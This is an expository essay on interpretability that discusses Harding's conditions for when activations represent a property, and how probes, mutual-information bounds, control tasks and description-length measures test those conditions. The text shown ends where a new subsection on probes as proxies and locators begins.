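# When neural activations count as representations: information, probing, use and error

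## What is meant by saying that activations represent something?

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Training sets the arithmetic in each layer, and nobody specifies what the intermediate numbers, called activations, are for. Yet researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, often say that activations represent something. For example, they say that one layer of a language model represents whether a noun is singular or plural, or that a network trained on the moves of a board game represents the state of the board.

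In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed a way to decide when the claim that activations represent something is justified. She collected three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept and worked out how to test each one on a real network. Several later papers have adopted her approach.

### Dividing a network in two

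The setting needs only a few pieces. A system S performs a task D, which is a finite set of inputs together with a measure of how good each output is. Take one input, s. Partway through the computation some part of the network has produced a list of numbers for that input. This list is the activation vector, h(s). Everything the network does to arrive at h(s) belongs to the upstream system, and everything it does with h(s) afterwards belongs to the downstream system:

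s → h(s) → S(s)

The researcher chooses where to cut the network. Cutting it after the third layer or after the twentieth gives different activation vectors for the same sentence, each with its own downstream system. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, Harding suggests taking h(s) to be the running vector that the model keeps for one position in the text, read at a chosen layer. The layers below are upstream and the layers above are downstream. The output S(s) is a probability for each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The two-step picture is a simplification here, because the later layers also use the vectors at other positions, so the vector at one position is seldom the only route from input to output.

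Running every input s in the task's input set D through the network gives one vector, h(s), per input. Together these vectors form the pattern of activations, h(D) = {h(s) | s ∈ D}. Harding asks what it takes for h(D) to represent a property Z, which is a feature of the input with a finite set of labels. Z might be the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, with the labels singular and plural, or a word's part of speech. Harding writes the true answer for each input as a probability distribution over the labels, which allows for inputs that don't determine a single label.

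### A loose sense and an explanatory sense

In much of machine learning, "representation" is nearly a synonym for "intermediate activation", so the question would sound odd. On that usage, the activation h(s) is a representation by definition, whatever its values are and whether or not later layers use them, so there is nothing to test.

*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review by neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers, sets out a version of the loose sense that at least specifies what is being represented. An internal state represents x whenever it carries information about x, meaning that it depends statistically on x and the dependence is not spurious. By this standard, any non-constant function of some data represents the data, and a person's heart rate represents how excited they are. The review defends this usage as convenient because it lets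 engineers ask, without first settling what a representation really is, whether an activation keeps all the information a task needs and discards the rest.

The same review also describes the drawbacks of defining representation by information alone. Such a definition gives no basis for calling a visual state mistaken. Someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image will reach to the left for an object on the right, and we would naturally say that their visual system has got the location wrong. Yet their visual states carry just as much information about location as anyone else's. The definition also leaves unclear what a state is about. A cell in the visual cortex that responds to a bright patch beside a dark one correlates with an edge in the image, the boundary of an object and a bit of surface texture, and on the loose reading it plausibly represents all of them at once.

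Some philosophers are less tolerant of the loose sense. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, argues that machine learning researchers use the word so liberally that it no longer picks out a useful theoretical kind. He repeats the philosopher Ramsey's complaint that the representational theory of mind is turning into the "causally relevant to the processing theory of mind". Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, are more charitable. They suppose that people chose the word because they assumed that activations encode something the network can use. If so, a researcher who says "representation" loosely may still need to give evidence for the stricter claim.

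The stricter sense comes from the philosophy of cognitive science, where a representation is something we posit to explain what a system does. Nicholas Shea, whose theory Harding uses to motivate her conditions, calls representation a central explanatory tool of the cognitive sciences but grants that there is no strong consensus yet about its nature. Harding ties this sense to the counterfactual that the network would have failed at the task if it had not represented Z.

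Neither version of the loose sense can support that sentence. If every intermediate activation is a representation, a network cannot have activations without representing. If representing means carrying information, the "had it not" part makes sense, but the "would have failed" part need not follow. An activation vector can correlate with Z even when later layers do not use the correlation, and then erasing it would not change the output.

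### The doctor and the patient

Harding uses an invented exchange with GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an illustration. Given the text "The doctor told the patient she was unwell. Who was unwell?", the model answers "the patient". When "she" is changed to "he", it answers "the doctor". Only the pronoun has changed, and English grammar allows either reading of both sentences. A natural hypothesis is that GPT-3 represents the doctor as male, and perhaps the patient as female.

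The hypothesis explains nothing if it means only that GPT-3 has activation vectors for the word "doctor". GPT-3 has these vectors at every layer, but so would a model that answered "the patient" both times.

Suppose next that someone shows that the vectors for occupation words correlate with the gender that people associate with each occupation. This is better evidence, but it fits two quite different explanations. In one, an intermediate vector labels the doctor as male, and later layers compare that label with the pronoun. In the other, the model has learned a direct association between "he" and "doctor" from its training text, and it doesn't use the gender information in its middle layers. Both explanations fit the same pair of answers. If we could change the label on the doctor and leave everything else alone, the answer to the "she" sentence should shift towards "the doctor" under the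 first explanation and stay the same under the second. Only the explanatory sense of "represents" commits the speaker to the first explanation, and that commitment makes the claim worth testing.

The difference matters in practice. Harding points out that attempts to "de-bias" a model by editing its internal states implicitly make the same kind of claim about representation. If the model wasn't using the gender information in those states, removing it won't stop the biased answers.

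She argues that we cannot evaluate the doctor hypothesis without an account of what "represents" means, and that this account should, at least in principle, yield a test. She does not claim that the hypothesis is true, or even plausible, and any real explanation of such behaviour would be far more complicated.

She also does not assume that language models have internal representations of linguistic properties, though she finds the idea compelling. The alternative is what philosophers call an error theory, on which talk of representations in these models is mistaken. She explains this possibility using the vision scientist David Marr's three levels for describing an information-processing system: what it computes, the algorithm and representations it uses, and the physical or numerical machinery that carries out the algorithm. If the error theory is right, we can describe a language model's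 inputs and outputs, and its arithmetic, but no description at the middle level, such as the hypothesis about the doctor, is true.

### Vehicle, content and aboutness

A claim that activations represent something involves a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the state that does the representing. In a network it is something numerical, such as the activity of a neuron or a pattern of activation vectors. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as that the noun is plural or that the doctor is male. The two are easy to confuse, and Williams and colleagues observe that interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for both, sometimes meaning a direction in activation space and sometimes meaning a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the difference with a network that sorts pictures of animals from pictures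 of inanimate objects. Knowing which properties of the picture the network detects (fur, scales, feathers) doesn't tell us where inside the network it encodes them, or vice versa.

A representation affects later layers only through its vehicle, the activation values, which those layers multiply and add. The property represented, such as plurality, is not itself an input to this arithmetic. Tests of a representational claim therefore have to intervene on the activation values, even though the claim is about the property they represent.

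Harding takes the whole pattern h(D) to be the primary vehicle because a single activation vector is informative only given some way of decoding it, and a decoding depends on how the vectors vary across many inputs. Saying that one vector represents a noun as plural is therefore shorthand for saying that it falls among the plurals, given how the vectors in this pattern vary with number. One pattern can also be the vehicle for several contents at once, so the same activations may carry both a noun's number and the grammatical structure of the sentence around it.

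Philosophers call the relation between vehicle and content intentionality, or aboutness, which has nothing to do with intending to act. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, put aboutness at the centre of their definition. They say that a pattern of neural activations is a representation "when it represents *something*". A representation is always of some feature, and they require an appropriate correspondence between the activations and features of the input data. They paraphrase Harding's conditions to say when that correspondence holds.

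Saying that activations represent something is not a claim about what a model consciously thinks, if it thinks anything. Harding restricts her account to subpersonal representations, which belong to a component of a system. Yetman's typical examples are the cognitive map, the feature detector and the parse tree (a diagram of a sentence's grammatical structure). A person or animal need not be able to introspect any of these to have them in its brain. Someone can accept that a layer of GPT-3 represents the doctor as male and still deny that GPT-3 believes anything about doctors.

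### Harding's three conditions

Harding suggests that a pattern of activations h(D) represents a property Z if three conditions hold:

- Information: the pattern of activations carries information about Z.
- Use: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: it is possible, at least in principle, for the activation vector of a particular input to be wrong about Z.

The first is statistical. Harding defines it precisely using mutual information and tests it by training a probe, a separate classifier that predicts Z from the activations. The second excludes correlations the network does not use, like those in the doctor example, and connects the representation to the network's successes. The third accounts for the network's failures, which researchers want to understand and which are largely why they try to explain the network. One such failure occurs when a vector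 leads the later layers to treat an input as having a label it does not have.

All three conditions are easy to see in a small system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), whose writing Thomas Icard led, restates them and applies them to a small circuit that compares two pairs of pictures, one of shapes and one of faces. The circuit should answer yes if both pairs match or if neither does. One internal variable records whether the shapes are the same, another records whether the two facial expressions are the same, and the output depends on whether these variables agree. When the circuit runs normally, the face variable correlates perfectly with sameness of expression, so it carries the information. The circuit needs that variable to be right in order to answer correctly, so it uses the information. The variable can also be in error. If somebody forces it to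 0, for "different", while both faces are smiling, it is wrong about the faces, and the circuit gives the wrong answer as long as the shape variable is right. The conditions are harder to apply to a trained network, largely because it has no such labelled variables.

Harding does not intend her three conditions to be necessary and sufficient, although her formula, with its "if", reads like a sufficient condition. She calls them "important building blocks in a theory of representation", which different theories will use in different ways, and concedes that they give little guidance on how to fix exactly which content a state has. In a footnote, she adds that this warning is mainly for philosophers, and that researchers working on language models could in practice treat the conditions as roughly necessary and sufficient in a wide range of experiments. Later papers interpret the conditions differently.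 Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that a pattern which meets all three can be called a representation, which is close to what Harding allows practitioners and stronger than what she tells philosophers. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* says that the conditions "should be satisfied", which sounds more like a list of requirements. Other authors have proposed rival lists, and Baker and colleagues doubt that any single concept would satisfy everyone, even among themselves.

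Harding defines use in terms of performing task D, so on this account a pattern of activations represents a property relative to a task. A model may need information about whether the subject is singular to choose between "wave" and "waves", but not use it when judging whether the sentence is cheerful. The claim "this layer represents number" is therefore incomplete unless it names the task. The task need not be one the model was trained on. GPT-3 was trained to predict the next token, but in the doctor example its task is to work out whom a pronoun refers to.

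Harding stipulates the task partly to avoid the symbol grounding problem, an older dispute that is now about whether a language model's internal states mean anything about the world independently of human interpretation. She argues that her project is needed whichever side is right. If models can represent the world, researchers still have to find out which features of it a given model represents. Even if models cannot, representational explanations of their behaviour remain useful, and researchers still need a principled way to identify the states those explanations refer to.

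## When do activations carry information about a property?

Activations carry information about a property when knowing the activation vector reduces our uncertainty about the input's label. Mutual information, a quantity from Claude Shannon's theory of communication, measures this reduction, but nobody can calculate it directly on a real network.

### Entropy and mutual information

If we draw an input at random from the task, its label Z and its activation vector h are both random variables. How often each input occurs depends on the setting, so the same layer can carry different amounts of information about Z when the model classifies the sentiment of film reviews and when it completes computer code.

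The entropy of Z measures how uncertain we are about the label before we look at the activations:

H(Z) = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z)

Here p(z) is the probability of label z, and the sum runs over all the labels. The term −log₂ p(z) measures surprise. It is 0 for a label that was certain, 1 for one with probability one half, and about 3.3 for one with probability one tenth. Entropy is the average surprise, measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. Two equally common labels have an entropy of 1 bit.

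The conditional entropy, H(Z|h), measures the uncertainty that remains once we know the activation vector. For each vector, take the entropy of the label given that vector, then average over vectors. If every vector settles the label, H(Z|h) is 0. If the vectors have nothing to do with the labels, it equals H(Z). Mutual information is the difference between the two:

I(Z;h) = H(Z) − H(Z|h)

The mutual information I(Z;h) lies between 0 and the label's entropy H(Z), and it is 0 only when the vector and the label are statistically independent. As a first step, Harding says that h(D) carries information about Z when I(Z;h) is sufficiently high.

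H(Z) is easy to estimate by counting labels, but H(Z|h) is much harder because it depends on p(z|h), the true probability of each label given each vector. Activation vectors often have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, and the same vector rarely appears twice, so counting doesn't work and researchers train a probe instead.

### Probes

A probe, g, takes an activation vector and outputs a probability for each label of Z. To train it, the researcher runs labelled inputs through the network, saves the activation vectors, and fits the probe to the pairs of vector and label. The network's weights stay fixed during this training.

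Training lowers the probe's cross-entropy loss. For an input whose true label is z, the loss is −log₂ g(z|h), the surprise of z under the probe's probabilities. The loss is 0.15 bits if the probe gives the true label a probability of 0.9, 1 bit at 0.5, and 6.6 bits at 0.01. If an input can have more than one label, the loss is the average surprise over its true label distribution.

The researcher then measures the probe's loss on held-out inputs, which were not used in training. A flexible probe can memorise its training pairs, so a low loss on them shows very little. Harding calls a probe successful when its average loss on the held-out test set falls below some threshold. A property is decodable from activations when someone can train a successful probe for it.

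### Why a low loss guarantees information

The link between a probe's loss and mutual information takes only a few lines. Write L(g) for the probe's expected loss, meaning its average over random draws from the task. Then:

L(g) = average of −log₂ g(z|h)

H(Z|h) = average of −log₂ p(z|h)

The first line uses the probe's probabilities and the second uses the true ones. Subtracting the second from the first gives:

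L(g) − H(Z|h) = average of log₂ [p(z|h) / g(z|h)]

For any one vector, the average on the right is Σ p(z|h) log₂ [p(z|h) / g(z|h)]. This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the probe's probabilities from the true ones, and it is never negative. To see why, turn the fraction upside down, which flips the sign. The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, so:

Σ p(z|h) log₂ [g(z|h) / p(z|h)] ≤ log₂ Σ g(z|h) ≤ log₂ 1 = 0

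The probe's expected loss is therefore at least H(Z|h). In other words, no probe can do better on average than one that outputs the true probabilities. Putting L(g) in place of H(Z|h) in the definition of mutual information gives the bound:

I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L(g)

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, gave this argument for probes, and Harding builds on it. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, rearrange it as an equation:

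L(g) = H(Z) − I(Z;h) + average KL divergence

Two probes trained on the same activations share the first two terms, so any difference in their expected loss comes from their own errors. A lower loss at layer ten than at layer five, however, could mean that layer ten carries more information, or only that the probe fits it better.

Pimentel and colleagues applied the bound to BERT, a language model from 2018 that produces a vector for each word in a sentence. For English parts of speech, with sixteen possible labels, they estimated H(Z) at 3.61 bits. They trained fifty probes, kept the one with the lowest validation loss, and measured a test loss of 0.23 bits. If the test loss is close to the expected loss, the vectors carry at least 3.38 of the 3.61 bits.

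That assumption is safer for English, with about 25,000 test words, than for Marathi, with 412. For Marathi, the entropy was 3.17 bits and the loss 0.76, which gives a bound of 2.41 bits. BERT's vectors may carry less information about parts of speech in Marathi than in English. But the Marathi probes also had only about 3,000 training words, compared with 204,000 for English, and the bound is consistent with either explanation.

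### Three small cases

If half the subjects in a set of sentences are singular and half are plural, the entropy of grammatical number, H(Z), is 1 bit. If a probe then predicts number with an expected loss of 0.3 bits, the activations carry at least 0.7 bits of information about number and could carry up to the full 1 bit.

If 90% of the subjects are singular, the entropy drops to 0.469 bits, because we can usually guess the label. A probe could ignore the vector and always output 0.9 for singular and 0.1 for plural. If we count the more probable label as its answer, it is right 90% of the time. Its expected loss is 0.9 × 0.152 + 0.1 × 3.322 = 0.469 bits, which equals the entropy, so the bound is 0 and the probe's accuracy is not evidence that the vectors carry information about number.

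The same accuracy would mean something different if the labels were balanced. A probe that is right 90% of the time on balanced labels, and always gives its answer a probability of 0.9, also has a loss of 0.469 bits. But the labels now have an entropy of 1 bit, so the activations carry at least 0.531 bits of information about them. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) raises the general problem by asking whether a hypothetical probe's score of 87.8 is high or low. One way to answer is to compare the score with that of always choosing the most common label.

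If Harding's success threshold were set at 0.5 bits, the probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.1 for every vector would count as successful on the 90/10 sentences. She notes that the amount of information a successful probe guarantees depends on H(Z). Success guarantees some information only if the threshold is below H(Z).

The third case separates information from correlation. Suppose the activation vector has two coordinates, a and b, each either 0 or 1, and that the four combinations are equally common. The subject is plural exactly when the coordinates differ, a rule known as exclusive-or:

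| a | b | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | singular |
| 0 | 1 | plural |
| 1 | 0 | plural |
| 1 | 1 | singular |

Half the subjects are plural whether *a* is 0 or 1, and the same holds for *b*, so each coordinate alone has zero correlation and zero mutual information with number. Together, the two coordinates determine the label and carry the full 1 bit. A researcher who checked the coordinates one at a time would wrongly conclude that this part of the network carries no information about number.

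A linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of the coordinates before turning it into probabilities, would also miss it. Its lowest possible loss here is 1 bit, which it gets by outputting 50/50 every time. A small neural network would learn the rule easily, though whether such a probe should count is a separate question.

### Information that nobody can extract

A low loss guarantees that information is present, but a high loss doesn't show that it is missing. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computation could decrypt them, and mutual information doesn't depend on how much computation that would take.

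A layer could store each sentence's label under strong encryption, with enough random padding that no two vectors look alike. Each vector would still determine its label, so H(Z|h) would be 0 and I(Z;h) would be at its maximum, H(Z). But no probe that anyone could train in practice would do better than one that ignores the vectors. The probe's loss would stay at about H(Z), so the lower bound on I(Z;h), which is H(Z) minus the loss, would stay at about 0.

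By the first step of Harding's account, the encrypted layer carries information about the label, since the mutual information is high. But her final definition says that h(D) carries information about Z if and only if "we can find a successful probe", so the answer depends on what "find" means. She defines a probe as a function from activation vectors to probabilities over labels, and the true p(z|h) is such a function, with a loss of exactly H(Z|h). If finding a probe only requires that one exist, her definition amounts to a threshold on mutual information, and the layer meets it. If it requires that we can train one, the definition is stricter than that threshold, and the layer does not meet it. The second reading fits her better, because her probes learn from labelled examples and she treats a successful one as a demonstration of how the information could be decoded.

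Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paraphrase of the condition mentions trainability explicitly. They first say that the activations "correlate" with Z, and then, more formally, that the mutual information is high enough "such that we could train a successful probe". The exclusive-or case is a reason not to read "correlate" as a claim about each coordinate separately. The formal version wrongly suggests that enough mutual information would make a probe trainable. The encrypted layer already has the maximum, and we still could not train a successful probe on it. However, if we read Harding's "find" as "train", Harding's condition and the formal paraphrase give the same result for that layer. Xu and colleagues instead changed the measure, defining a "usable" information that counts only what a chosen family of predictors can extract.

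### What a single vector tells us

Mutual information depends on how activations vary across inputs. If we fix one input, its activation vector is a constant, and a constant has zero mutual information with anything. Yet we want to say that the vector for one sentence carries information about that sentence's subject.

Harding allows this, but only relative to a way of decoding the whole pattern, such as a successful probe. Having fixed one, she defines the information that h(s) carries about Z, relative to that probe, as the negative entropy of the probe's prediction:

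−H(g(h(s)))

For two labels, a 50/50 prediction scores −1, a 90/10 prediction scores −0.469, and a completely certain prediction scores 0, the maximum. The more certain the prediction, the higher the score and the more information the vector carries relative to the probe.

This formula does not include the true label. If the probe gives "singular" a probability of 0.99, the vector scores −0.08 whether the subject is singular or plural. Harding intends this, because she is measuring only how uncertain the prediction is. It also allows for her misrepresentation condition, which would make little sense if a vector stopped carrying information whenever the prediction was wrong.

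Other measures for single cases do depend on the true label. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) uses one based on usable information. It is negative when a model predicts the true label less well with the input than without it, so a confident mistake lowers the vector's score.

Because the score does not depend on the true label, it matters that the probe is successful. A useless probe that assigned probability 0.99 to a random label would give every vector a score near the maximum. For an ideal probe, which outputs the true probabilities, the average of the single-vector scores is −H(Z|h), and adding H(Z) gives the mutual information of the whole pattern.

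### Correlations that a system could exploit

With thousands of coordinates and only ten sentences, we should expect a few coordinates to be positive for the plural sentences and negative for the singular ones by chance. Such a coordinate correlates with grammatical number in those ten sentences but doesn't help predict it in a new one.

Shea's theory of representation excludes cases like this by requiring correlational information to be exploitable. For Shea, one thing carries correlational information about another when its state changes the probability of the other's state. To be exploitable, the correlation must hold across some region of values. It must also hold for a "univocal" reason, a requirement meant to rule out coincidence.

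Harding argues that a successful probe shows that both conditions hold. The inputs that make up the task determine the region. She takes generalisation as the hallmark of a correlation that holds for a reason rather than by coincidence, meaning that the state of one thing predicts the state of the other in new cases. A successful probe predicts the property from the activations for new inputs in its test set. The coordinates that correlate by chance in the ten-sentence example would fail this test.

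I think testing a probe on unseen inputs works well for ruling out pure chance, but less well for ruling out other problems. The test inputs come from the same task as the training inputs, so they share its quirks. If the plural sentences happen to be longer, a probe could do well on unseen sentences by picking up length. Generalisation also doesn't show that the probe succeeds for a single reason. It might rely on the ending of the noun in half the sentences and on words like "these" in the other half, and still generalise.

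Exploitable, in any case, doesn't mean exploited, which is why Harding has a separate condition for use.

### No layer adds information

The network computes h(s) from s and nothing else. Anyone who has the input could therefore calculate the activation vector, and could predict Z at least as well as someone who has only the vector. This is the data-processing inequality:

I(Z;h) ≤ I(Z;s)

No layer carries more information about a property than the input does. The vector at one position in the text can still gain information from layer to layer, because the model can add information from other words in the input. For example, the word "love" alone could be a noun or a verb. In "love is blind", its vector can carry the information that it is a noun only after the model has brought in the neighbouring words.

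Pimentel and colleagues assume that BERT never produces the same vectors for two different sentences, which they consider a mild assumption if we ignore the limited precision of computer arithmetic. One could then in principle recover the sentence from the vectors, so the vectors carry exactly as much information about syntax as the sentence does. If probing aims to measure mutual information, we know the answer before training any probe. They conclude that probing for linguistic properties "may not be a well grounded enterprise at all", and suggest that future work study how easily a probe can extract the information.

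This is also a good reason for Harding not to stop at her first step. If the sentence determines the label, any layer that gives every sentence its own vector has the maximum mutual information with that label, even if the network's weights are random and untrained. If a threshold on mutual information were the only test, such a layer would count as carrying information about almost any property. Requiring that a probe can be trained to predict the property from the layer's activations at least makes it possible for a layer to fail.

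Processing can change how accessible the information is. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (2021) explains that a network's learned activations can have more usable information about the label than the raw input has, although they cannot have more mutual information with the label.

A probe can do worse on activations that carry at least as much information, if that information is harder to extract. Pimentel and colleagues compared BERT with fastText, a method that gives each word one fixed vector regardless of the sentence around it. They assume that BERT's vector for a word identifies the word, so it must carry at least as much information about part of speech as the fastText vector. But for Turkish, the probe on BERT had a higher loss (0.36 bits) than the probe on fastText (0.23 bits), and the BERT probe did better in only five of the eleven languages. Pimentel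 and colleagues attribute the reversals to the difficulty of learning the right function from a limited training set, which for Turkish contained about 38,000 words.

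## Which probes count, and what does a successful one show?

A layer loses nothing about a sentence if it gives every sentence its own activation vector. A flexible enough probe, with enough labelled examples, could then learn to predict almost any property from that layer. We would learn little about the network from the probe's success, because the probe alone might have learned to tell, say, nouns from verbs. Researchers proposed most of the remedies for this problem in 2019 and 2020. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts that several years of probing had by then produced a rich catalogue of the information in activations.

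### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested whether popular probes could learn labels that have nothing to do with grammar. They started with part-of-speech tagging, using about 40,000 English sentences and 45 possible tags. For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept that tag the same wherever the word occurred. "Dog" might be tagged as a verb in every sentence and "the" as an adverb. A probe can predict these tags only by identifying the word from its vector and memorizing that word's tag.

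They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones. Their main experiments used ELMo, a language model from 2018 with two layers that take context into account. On the first of these layers, they found:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
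| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are almost equally accurate on real tags. But the 1,000-unit probe is almost as accurate when it has to memorise arbitrary tags, so its 97.3% on real tags is weaker evidence that ELMo had organised its activations by part of speech. Shrinking the hidden layer reduced this memorisation. The most popular way of restraining probes was dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, but it did not reliably help.

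The flexible probe also often tagged singular names ending in -s, such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural names. The linear probe did this much less. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the flexible probe was combining separate signs that a word is plural and that it is a name. If so, the mistake came from the probe and doesn't show that ELMo represents "Systems" as a plural name.

Selectivity is also an imperfect measure, because the score on random tags depends on the activations as well as the probe. The same linear probe scored 71.2% on random tags from ELMo's first layer but only about 65% from its second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is harder to read from the second layer. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) discusses this problem after finding that its own probe, which prompts the language model itself, was the worst in its comparison by selectivity, although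 another of the paper's tests had suggested the opposite. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. Low selectivity can therefore mean either that the probe memorises too easily or that the vectors make the word easy to identify.

Researchers still use control tasks despite this. For instance, *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) assigns random tags to words in the same way, as a comparison for its part-of-speech results.

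### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has the activation vectors and their labels, while Bob has only the vectors. Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. If both of them have the same probe g, each label costs its surprise under that probe, −log₂ g(z|h), so a probe with a low loss gives a short message. But Bob doesn't start with the trained probe, and the message has to pay for that too:

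description length = bits for the probe + bits for the labels given the probe

They estimate the total in two ways. The variational code includes the probe's weights in the message, using fewer bits for weights that can be imprecise without harming the predictions. In the online code, Alice sends only labels, and she encodes the first 0.1% of them without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and Alice uses hers to encode the next batch. They retrain on everything sent so far and repeat until Bob has all the labels. If the probe learns the rule from few examples, the later batches take few bits to send.

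Voita and Titov repeated the experiment with real and random tags on ELMo, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. On the first contextual layer, accuracy was 97.5% for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, not a large difference. Under the variational code, the description length was 85 kilobits for the real tags and 470 for the random ones. The method also prunes units the probe doesn't need, leaving 55 and 35 units in the two hidden layers for the real tags, and 272 and 260 for the random ones.

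In the lowest layer, where each word has one vector regardless of context, the probe was more accurate on the random tags (96.3%) than on the real ones (93.7%), so its selectivity was negative. Yet the random tags took 267 kilobits to describe and the real tags only 163. Across ten probe designs on this layer, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

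Measuring description length removes the need to choose a probe size by hand, but the result still depends on how the probe learns. The variational code depends on which weights Alice and Bob agree in advance to treat as likely, and the online code depends on the training procedure.

### The argument for the best probe available

Pimentel and colleagues argue that if probing is meant to measure mutual information, one should always use the most accurate probe, however complex it is. Their argument follows from the bound in the previous section, I(Z;h) ≥ H(Z) − L(g). Suppose that the labels have an entropy of 1 bit, and that a linear probe has an expected loss of 0.4 bits and a larger network a loss of 0.2. The linear probe then shows that the activations carry at least 0.6 bits of information about the label, and the larger network shows that they carry at least 0.8. Both bounds are correct,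 but the second is tighter.

Hewitt and Liang asked whether a successful probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or that the probe has "just learned the task". Pimentel and colleagues call this a false dichotomy. A probe can predict labels on new inputs only if the activations carry information about those labels, so the two possibilities do not differ in terms of mutual information.

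Each word has a fixed random tag, so any vector that identifies the word also determines the tag. The activations therefore carry information about the random tags, and a probe that predicts the tags is using that information. Anyone who thinks this success shouldn't count needs a reason other than lack of information.

Instead of random labels, Pimentel and colleagues compare the activations with a stripped-down version of themselves. A function c replaces each contextual vector with one that depends only on the word, and they define the gain as:

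gain = I(Z;h) − I(Z;c(h))

This measures how much information the context adds. For part of speech, their estimates for BERT were often no higher than those for the word alone, as in the Turkish result in the previous section. For dependency labels, which describe grammatical relations such as subject and object, the estimates for BERT were higher in every language they analysed, but by at most 12%.

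I think "Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure" is right that the best-performing probe gives the tightest estimate of mutual information. But mutual information is seldom the quantity we want because, as the paper itself points out, BERT's vectors carry as much information about a sentence's linguistic properties as the sentence does. The interesting question is how easily a probe can extract that information, and answering it requires limiting the probe or measuring how much effort it needs.

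*Pareto Probing* (2020), to which Pimentel also contributed, accepts this and measures both accuracy and complexity. A probe is Pareto optimal if no other probe is both more accurate and less complex, and the set of such probes forms a frontier. Neither of the two probes with a hidden layer in the table above beats the other on both measures, because the 1,000-unit probe is 0.1 points more accurate than the 10-unit probe but a hundred times wider. The paper proposes comparing layers by the area under their frontiers. This area is finite only if researchers cap complexity, and they still have to decide how to measure it. Counting hidden units, for example, can't rank a linear probe, which has none.

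Xu and colleagues' usable information, which the previous section mentioned, builds the limit into the measure of information itself. Choose a family of probes, V. Then find the lowest expected loss that any member of V can achieve when it sees the activation vector, and the lowest when it doesn't:

usable information = (lowest loss in V without h) − (lowest loss in V with h)

In the exclusive-or case from the previous section, the activations carry 0 bits of information usable by linear probes and 1 bit usable by small neural networks. If V, the set of allowed probes, contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

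We can specify the family of probes a result applies to instead of arguing about which probe is correct. But that doesn't tell us which family matters for a claim about representation.

### Linear probes and the linear representation hypothesis

Linear probes are the most common family. With two labels, a linear probe takes a weighted sum of the activations, which amounts to measuring how far the activation vector extends along one direction in activation space.

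A linear probe computes a weighted sum of activations, which is also the first step a unit in the network's next layer performs. So if a linear probe can read grammatical number from the activations, a single later unit could in principle do the same in one step. The network would need several steps to extract information that only a deep probe can read. Linear probes were also the most selective in Hewitt and Liang's part-of-speech experiments, with almost no loss of accuracy.

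The linear representation hypothesis is a stronger claim about networks themselves. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (Wang, Mallinar and colleagues, 2026) states it as the claim that concepts form linear subspaces of a network's activations. For a property with two labels, the subspace may be a single direction, and moving a vector along it changes the label. Barez and colleagues list the hypothesis among the core hypotheses of interpretability. Its supporters rely partly on experiments that change or remove such directions and observe the output, because a linear probe alone can't show that the rest of the network uses the direction.

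Some evidence goes against the hypothesis in its universal form. Hewitt and Liang also probed ELMo for dependency edges, which link each word to the word it depends on in the sentence. A bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words, was 89.0% accurate, and a probe with two hidden layers was 93.9% accurate. They concluded that the bilinear probe cannot extract some information about sentence structure. The probe with hidden layers also scored 92.0% on the control version of the task, so part of its advantage may come from what the probe itself learned. When they tuned both probes for selectivity, the gap was smaller, with the bilinear probe at 91.0% and the other at 92.8%. Harding also cites Ravfogel and colleagues, who removed the information that linear probes could find and could still train a non-linear probe to predict the property.

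A linear probe's success is also weak evidence for the hypothesis. Linear probes are more flexible than they sound because activation vectors have so many dimensions. In 768 dimensions, the size of the standard BERT model's vectors, a linear probe can separate any two-way labelling of up to 769 vectors, unless the vectors happen to line up in a special way. Testing on held-out inputs reveals when a probe has only memorised its training set, but success on them doesn't show that the network arranged its activations along the direction the probe found. As we'll see, linear probes often succeed even on networks with random weights.

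### Probes as proxies and as locators

Harding argues that the literature on choosing probes mixes two uses of them. A probe can serve as a proxy for how the downstream system reads information about a property, or it can help locate layers worth investigating.

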